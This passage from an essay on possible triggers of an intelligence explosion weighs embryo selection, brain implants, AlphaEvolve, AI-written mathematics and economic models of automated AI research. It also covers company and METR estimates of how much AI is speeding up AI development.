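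The main scientific objection is that real scores are much less accurate. A standard deviation of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ. If a score explains only 5%, the standard deviation among siblings falls to 2.4 points, and choosing the best of ten embryos gains less than 4. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal *Cell* in 2019 that selection with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points. They also found that, in large families, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

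Other problems would remain even with better data. Polygenic scores are less accurate within families, because some of what they detect in the general population is the effect of the home. They are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. A variant that raises a score can also raise disease risk. The estimates for repeated selection are the least certain, because they assume that thousands of small effects keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived. Nobody has shown that the eggs and sperm needed for repeated selection would be safe to use in humans.

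Even if all of this worked, the feedback would be very slow. Suppose selected children start doing research at 25 and immediately improve the method for the next generation. Five rounds would take 125 years. An AI company that needs three months to train a model could complete 500 rounds in the same period.

Repeated embryo selection in the laboratory would shorten the time between generations. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, but the resulting child would need about 25 more years to grow up and begin doing research. The method could produce one large jump in intelligence after about 30 years. A second jump that depended on the ideas of those people would take another 30.

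A modest gain could still matter over several decades, because it has its largest effect among the most able people. If a group's average IQ rises by 11.5 points and its spread stays the same, about nine times as many members have an IQ above 145. If parents used embryo selection for one child in ten, the whole generation would have nearly twice as many such people. That could noticeably increase the supply of scientists, starting about 25 years later. Embryo selection would have a major effect on AI progress only if other routes took at least that long.

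### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface could enhance adults, so there would be no wait for children to grow up. It records signals from the brain, and sometimes sends signals back, so that a person can use a computer directly. Vinge named such interfaces as one route to superhuman intelligence.

So far, implants have mainly restored abilities that people had lost. A Stanford team reported in 2023 that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that another patient's implant identified his intended words with about 97% accuracy. Neuralink implanted a device with 1,024 electrodes in its first patient in January 2024, and had twelve users by September 2025. These users can control a cursor or play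 games by thinking about movement.

These results are valuable for the patients, but they don't show that an implant can make a healthy person better at research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people can get most of the benefit of being connected to a computer without surgery. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the hard part is making sense of them. A researcher who received a paper through an implant would still have to understand it. Sending out finished thoughts faster would save some typing, but typing takes little time compared with having a good idea.

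An implant would help much more if it could add memory or reasoning that the brain used as its own. Engineers would have to learn how each recipient's brain represents ideas, because this varies between people, and connect to far more neurons than present devices reach. Each new version would also need surgery and clinical trials, which take years. AI already translates recorded brain signals into words, and better AI will probably improve this translation before anyone adds a new mental ability. If the added reasoning came from a computer, that computer would already have to reason well, and AI developers could use it without the implant.

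## AlphaEvolve and other inventions made with AI

AI has already helped people make inventions, from faster software to mathematical proofs. Such inventions strengthen the feedback loop if they speed up AI research, but most have had little effect on it so far. One of the clearest exceptions came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has shortened the training of the language models it runs on.

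### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a kind of artificial evolution in which computer programs take the place of organisms. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a good program from a database of earlier attempts, and a few others as inspiration.
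2. It puts them into a prompt for a language model, usually with their scores.
3. The language model writes a change to the program.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. The new version goes into the database, where a high score makes it a likely starting point for later changes.

The language model's mistakes are fairly harmless because the evaluator gives bad ideas low scores. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of its best earlier attempts, the results were clearly worse. The results were also worse when they used only a small language model. Better language models therefore improve AlphaEvolve, which is half of a feedback loop in which AlphaEvolve also improves language models.

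AlphaEvolve depended on earlier advances. Programmers had been evolving programs automatically for decades, and an earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, had combined evolution with a language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples from its model, whereas FunSearch could change only 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, released within months of AlphaEvolve, that matched or beat its reported results on five of nine benchmarks. If Google had not built AlphaEvolve, another group would probably have built something similar soon.

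### A famous result and a useful one

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the tables of numbers that computers multiply when they train a language model. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. For 56 years nobody found a better method that worked with ordinary numbers and that people could apply repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method that takes 48. This method needs complex numbers, but a catalogue at the Université de Lille lists a later variant that doesn't.

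For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method would need about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But Novikov and colleagues do not report using it to train Gemini, Google's language model. Methods like this also require extra additions, which can cancel the benefit on chips built for the ordinary method.

The saving in Gemini's training came from a less famous discovery. A chip can't work on a whole large matrix at once, so a program called a kernel cuts it into tiles and multiplies them piece by piece. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the tiles. The white paper reports this and three other improvements to Google's computing:

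| What AlphaEvolve improved | Effect on that part | Effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average | about 1% less training time |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | less spare capacity that no job can use | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| An attention kernel for running a transformer | 32% faster | not reported |
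| A circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip | fewer unnecessary bits | not reported |

Google made these measurements itself, although the scheduling figure comes from its working data centres and not just from a simulation. The circuit change was a smaller achievement than it may seem, because Google's chip-design software later detected the same unnecessary bits independently.

The figures for the matrix kernel also show that speeding it up further could have saved little training time. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel had been taking up only about 5% of it, so even a kernel that finished instantly would have saved no more than that.

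### How far savings of 1% can go

It takes about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve training time, since 0.99^69 is almost exactly 0.5. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report, that is equivalent to about 91 such savings a year. By this rough comparison, the better kernel equaled about four days of ordinary progress.

The savings could also speed up the search for more savings. Suppose AlphaEvolve finds one a month at first, and each shortens the next search by 1%. The first 69 would take 50 months instead of 69. If this continued forever, infinitely many searches would take a total of 100 months, much like the shrinking doubling times in Solomonoff's model.

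That calculation assumes that savings never get harder to find. If each takes 1% more searching than the one before, the feedback only just offsets the extra searching, and savings are still found about once a month. If each takes 5% more, the 69th takes about 14 months to find. The feedback is also slower in practice than in the example. Novikov and colleagues call the present gains "moderate" and write that these gains take months to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

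Matrix multiplication shows how a search can slow down long before it reaches any known limit. For very large matrices with n rows and columns, the number of calculations grows roughly as n^ω. The exponent ω is 3 for the school method, and it can't be below 2 because the answer contains n² numbers. According to the records listed in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026), mathematicians lowered the best known value from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.375 by 1990. In the 36 years since, it has fallen only to 2.371, about a hundredth as much.

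*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the record exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the gain came from a method the researchers developed themselves, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's improvements to that method. All else equal, the new exponent would reduce the work of multiplying matrices with a million rows by about 0.2%. Zadeh beat the record about two months later with a different procedure, and noted that the exponent alone doesn't show how large matrices must be before such a method becomes practical.

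Engineers can look for savings in more places than mathematicians working on a single exponent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data. Similar work had previously taken people months. The system also reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and Google now regularly uses it in designing TPUs. But the review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and no figure for how much the chips improved.

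Some of these savings will not accumulate over the years. A new chip needs new tiling rules, so part of AlphaEvolve's later work may only restore the efficiency engineers had already reached on the previous chip. On any one chip, kernel savings alone could at most produce a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe.

The payments company Klarna reports that it used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, a gain equal to the 69 small savings combined. The gain was probably this large because Klarna's software had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had already tuned. Gains like this help other companies catch up, but they don't necessarily speed up the most advanced AI research.

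In the earlier equation, a 1% saving raises the level of efficiency without changing the growth exponent. AlphaEvolve itself might raise the exponent slightly, because it does work that engineers used to do. Its kernel search replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. However, it works only on problems for which someone can write an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve has therefore strengthened the loop a little, but it isn't a trigger for an intelligence explosion.

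### Which inventions help AI research

AI can also contribute directly to AI research by designing chip layouts. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in hours. Google has since used the system for several generations of its TPU chips, though outside researchers dispute whether it does better than good commercial tools. Even an excellent layout doesn't affect AI research until the chips have been manufactured.

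Other inventions help mainly by earning money that companies can spend on computing power. Schrödinger, which makes software for designing drugs and materials, used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast. If this leads to a profitable drug, some of the profit may eventually pay for AI chips. That would take years, and people would have to decide at several points to spend the money on AI. The extra computing power would also count as an outside input unless AI had taken over producing it.

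AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is among the best-verified inventions made with AI. In a 2020 contest, the organisers compared its predictions with laboratory results that the competitors hadn't seen. It has been very useful to biologists and won a share of a Nobel Prize, but knowing the shape of a protein doesn't make a language model cheaper to train. AlphaFold contributes to AI development mainly through revenue from medicines, which take many years to develop. AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing up matrices has probably done more for the feedback loop than AlphaFold has.

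The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are harder to judge. They were written largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

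Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counted 14 others that the company had revised. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

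Checking the rest will take time. Some of the manuscripts are so badly written that specialists can't follow them. Even when there is a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

Most of the theorems would do little for AI research even if they were all correct. For example, one manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A correct proof would be a major result in computer science, establishing that computers can't efficiently find good approximate answers to certain problems, but it wouldn't give anyone a faster algorithm for them.

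The model that wrote the manuscripts could matter much more than the theorems. If it can solve difficult math problems, it may also be able to help with the mathematical parts of AI research. Its Lean proofs could be used to train later models, since reasoning training needs answers that a computer can check. The manuscripts are therefore better evidence that AI's abilities are growing than that mathematical discoveries will speed up that growth.

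### A century of invention in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the first atomic bombs would shrink to less than four months. They base the forecast mainly on the supply of research labour. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by a few percent.

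The equation for research gives a rough estimate of the labour needed. At λ = 0.6, working ten times as fast takes about 46 times as many researchers. The number also has to keep rising, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of US researchers took seventy years to grow a hundredfold. Repeating seventy years of progress in seven would therefore take both the 46-fold increase and another hundredfold increase, for a workforce about 4,600 times its original size. If AI research labour started level with human labour and grew 25-fold a year, it would pass that size in less than three years. On these assumptions, there would be enough research labour for the forecast to come true.

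Experiments are a more serious obstacle. Suppose developing a new material takes six years of thinking and four years of laboratory work. If AI reduced the thinking time to nothing, the project would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to help cut the laboratory work to a year.

The development of Covid-19 vaccines shows both how important these delays are and how much people can reduce them. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A faster designer could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but companies and regulators saved most of that time by overlapping the stages of testing and starting production before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

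A tenfold speed-up in medicine therefore isn't impossible, but besides capable AI, it would require companies to build laboratories and supply chains, and regulators to approve products much faster. Chan and colleagues also warn that in fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research. AlphaEvolve is similarly limited, because Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. A century of progress in a decade is much more plausible for software and mathematics than for medicine or materials.

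In this forecast, AI can already do the research before the century of invention begins, so most of the new technology would result from AI progress. Inventions in chips, energy and robotics could then speed up AI further, but they are among those that need factories first.

### Whether AI's main effect will come from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think that forecasts like this put too much weight on research. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that deliberate research explains only a modest part of economic growth, and that much of the rest comes from sources such as investment in more equipment. They conclude that AI that did ordinary jobs throughout the economy would add more to output than AI that did only research. They also argue that research jobs require a wide range of abilities, so by the time AI could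 fully replace researchers, it could replace many other workers too.

Investment and research are hard to separate. Without new inventions, a farmer can buy more horses but not a tractor, so some of the growth that economists credit to equipment depends on earlier research. Erdil and Barnett may therefore underestimate what research contributes, though they could still be right that broad automation would be worth more.

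Their argument also applies less well to AI research than to research in general. Much of AI research is done on computers, so an AI system can contribute without handling laboratory equipment. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster even though it could not do most other jobs at Google. AI research can also have a very large effect on how quickly AI improves, even if it is a very small part of the economy.

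Erdil and Barnett's view gives more importance to the route through money, in which AI systems doing ordinary work would earn income that companies could spend on more chips. The same systems might eventually run the chip production loop that Forethought describes. An explosion that began this way would depend on millions of separate decisions to use AI, and people would probably see the effects on jobs and output for years beforehand.

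## Automated AI research

In 2026 the most discussed trigger was a system that could do AI research by itself. Its copies, running in existing data centres, would enlarge the workforce that builds the next system. They would also replace human researchers, which is what raises the growth exponent p. AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, so there is more direct evidence about this trigger than about the others.

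Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run millions of automated researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the group allows for the figure being ten times too high or too low. The estimate counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which also has to serve customers. It also assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than present systems do.

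### One event or the end of a gradual rise

The day when AI research becomes automated is hard to identify, partly because of how automation is defined. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company could pass that point and still employ human researchers for years, because of regulation or because it was slow to change how it worked.

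*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen described much the same gradual path, in which AI first helps people write code, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research. The sample may not be typical, since the team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through its own contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the events in this section.

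OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgement, and that work they report as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

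A gradual rise could still end abruptly, depending on how far more of one kind of work can make up for too little of another. Suppose AI takes over 90% of research tasks and does them instantly, and all the human staff move to the remaining 10%. They can now do ten times as much of it. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the whole can go at most ten times as far. If the company can partly work around the scarce tasks, the ceiling is much higher. A formula in Tadepalli's paper gives the highest possible research capacity in both cases, compared with the human staff working alone:

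| Share of tasks that AI can do | Ceiling if tasks cannot replace each other | Ceiling with Tadepalli's central value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

In the middle column, people still hold research back severely when AI does 99% of the tasks, and automating the last 1% removes the ceiling. An invention that let AI do those last tasks could trigger an intelligence explosion, but only because earlier inventions had automated everything else. In the right-hand column, the ceiling is so high that a company would probably run short of computing power long before reaching it, so automating the last 1% would change little. Tadepalli's central value comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, and estimates for AI research itself range from fixed proportions to easy replacement.

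### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

For the loop to sustain itself, each gain in AI has to lead to a further gain that is proportionally at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues write this condition as a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. To estimate these elasticities, the group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

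| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of all research inputs combined | about 1 |
| Effect of capability on research effort | increase in effective research effort for each extra index point | the main unknown |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | index points that each doubling of efficiency adds | about 4.5 |

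The first value is 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The third value comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute.

For progress to hold its pace, the second factor has to be about 15%, meaning that each point makes research about 15% more productive. If efficiency doubles, the next model scores about 4.5 points higher, which at 15% a point roughly doubles research effort. Since the return to research is 1, efficiency then doubles again in about the same time. Above 15% a point, progress accelerates. At 9%, research effort rises by less than half, and the next doubling takes longer than the last.

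Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's record to estimate that each additional point raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a later survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests), Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and 16 successive increases of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain in people's own work also produces a smaller gain in research as a whole, because research also needs compute.

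The average is probably rising, though. According to the group, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A low average since early 2025 therefore doesn't rule out a value near the threshold for the newest models.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The group lists two published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across everything that goes into a model, 3.5 times a year and ten times a year. If the true figure is ten and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% exceeds it. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total inputs are growing faster but efficiency is not, the return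 to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to estimate the missing factor, using company budgets. They multiply the share of research spending used to run AI by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how much a one-point gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies of a model. For the factor to reach 15%, running AI would have to take up between half and all of the research budget. No company publishes its share. By this estimate, the condition looks hard to meet, but the multiplier combines results from two studies of different tasks and older models, and may be too low for research.

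### Growth spurts

Even if the product rose above 1, growth might accelerate only until a part that AI cannot improve as quickly limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Finding a better basic design for a model is harder to speed up because a convincing test can require a large training run.

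Cunningham and Manish Shetty have worked out a version of the idea that compares research to picking apples. An AI system quickly picks every apple below a certain height and then has nothing left to do. People pick the higher ones until a better system arrives with a longer reach. Progress would then come in bursts. The loop would look strong enough to sustain itself if measured during a burst, but it might look weak a few months later.

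A longer acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. AI systems might become much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, while getting better only slowly at work that takes judgement or experience of the world. The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so it could run without a comparable acceleration in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow form is more likely in the near term.

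They also describe a way out of it. A system optimising only for benchmark scores might discover, for example, a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which could improve a much wider range of abilities. This would be a single great invention of the kind Byrnes expects, but already partly automated AI research would have produced it.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

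Much of the debate before 2026 concerned the period after full automation, when progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. To estimate r, researchers compare how fast efficiency and research effort grew over the same years. Tadepalli, for example, puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and 2.4-fold for research staff, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli collects the other published estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

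| What improved | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software | Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

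Most central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models bears most directly on today's systems, and its range stays above 1. They measured research labour by counting published authors in a field, which misses unpublished work inside companies. The estimates could also be too high, since some of the gains behind them may have depended on growing compute, as the transformer's did. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including those would raise r.

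Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast an explosion might be. They average the central estimates for three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from the present pace, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast.

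The λ value of 1.40 is questionable because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is instead 0.6 and β is proportionally lower, r is still about 1.4, and the same calculation gives a time of about three years. An estimate of r therefore doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be, even if it shows whether progress would accelerate.

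The calculation also starts at today's pace, so it omits the burst of speed that millions of new researchers might bring on the first day, which would shorten the estimated time. But Chan and colleagues also leave out every bottleneck, and they warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

### Compute, training time and data

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments, and a million of them sharing the existing chips would each have very little compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other training, and about 10% into the final training of released models.

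Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to try to measure how far labour can replace compute. Their answer depended on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone, according to Chan and colleagues. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same factor. If a laboratory needs test runs a hundredth the size of its best model, the compute used to train that model is still enough for only about a hundred tests.

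If small experiments are informative enough, the obstacle is much less serious. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might learn to do so more reliably. But small experiments would have undervalued the transformer. Nobody has published the experiments that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose asking managers instead.

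Training time is another limit. The longest training runs take three months or more, but by the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, a year's worth of progress takes five weeks. Progress could be that fast only if training runs became much shorter or companies improved the same model repeatedly after pretraining. Reasoning training has produced large gains this way. How far such gains can go without a new pretrained model is unknown, and Ord's minimum generation time also applies to each round of improvement.

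Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028. AI research is better placed than most fields to cope with this shortage, because an AI system can make a change, test it and learn from the result.

### Capability and efficiency must both improve

Tadepalli's model covers the period before full automation. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The efficiency returns are 1.07 in the main estimate, barely above the threshold, and the capability returns are 3.45.

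Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that is automated from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of the work in METR's collection, and Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He counts only the part of the horizon's growth that came from better software, which is less than half by the estimate he uses.

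To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect a selection of weak and partly mismatched evidence. Efficiency gave the lower returns in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

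The margin on capability may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation, which rose from 1% of its research and development in March 2026 to 26% in August. The work outside that measure therefore shrank by about a quarter in five months, while the time-horizon method implies that AI should have become able to do about two-thirds of the remaining work in that time. If Anthropic's slower rate is right, Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns just below 1. This check is rough because a company may take months to hand over work that AI can already do, and because the formula assumes a steady rate.

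The model leaves out two effects that could matter more than these figures. Omitting experimental compute makes an explosion look easier. The model would also count an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task, which may make an explosion look harder. Tadepalli also notes that the model is unsuited to a world where people have no research tasks left.

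### What the companies measure

Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude completes the work and people supervise only at a high level. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work of developing its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company has not published the list of categories or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check whether the 26% includes the tasks that matter most for progress.

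The share of tasks that AI automates is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the other 74% could add much more speed, and most of the current benefit seems to come from such help.

Companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in October 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If productivity really doubled, and the newer model scored less than about five index points above Mythos 5, the doubling would satisfy Cunningham and colleagues'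 condition.

In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey on model use was weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Faster coding also may not speed up research by the same amount, because a person who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

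OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff or compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of staff or 30% of compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people produces as much as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true gain could be higher, because researchers might hesitate to give up colleagues for reasons other than productivity. Still, 1.7 is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that Cunningham and colleagues cite from METR's survey of technical workers, and far below 12.

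Researchers act as if the agents are useful. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top 10% of users each used at least $23,000 worth. These figures indicate how much AI labour goes into research, but heavier use does not establish that models are improving faster.

### An outside estimate of the acceleration

METR has looked for the effect in the models themselves. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, staff and training compute, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

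Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. If both estimates are right, AI's growing contribution accounted for nearly 40% of Anthropic's current pace.

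The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely adapted to the tests than other companies' models are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions two further reservations from the report: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

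Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

The public trend in Epoch AI's index was still steady in September 2026, which seems to conflict with a doubled pace. Unreleased models explain part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent system card, to 1.9. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view had expected companies to keep such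 models for themselves, mostly to preserve their lead or save compute. If companies do this, an explosion could be under way for some months before it is visible in released products.

A doubled pace would be a large effect, but it would not by itself show that the loop had become self-sustaining. The estimate of 9% for each index point implies that the three factors multiply to about 0.6. Each improvement from extra staff or compute would then lead to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. A loop well below the self-sustaining threshold can therefore more than double the effect of what people put in, as Fermi's pile did before the last control rod came out. Anthropic's staff and compute were still growing while METR took its measurements, and without that growth a loop of this strength would have slowed down.

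Anthropic's safety policy sets a lower threshold than self-sustaining growth. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the later assessment. She thought Anthropic had already passed the point that its policy describes as "dramatic acceleration".

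### How far ahead researchers can see

Forecasters have tended to expect less acceleration than METR now estimates. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% probability that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The doubling at Anthropic does not prove these forecasts wrong, because it was measured differently and at only one company.

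Predictions of complete automation vary more. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizon and find that it reaches projects of several months by mid-2028. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of the recent acceleration gives less than a year. This figure is the least reliable, because the acceleration is only about a year old and might be temporary.

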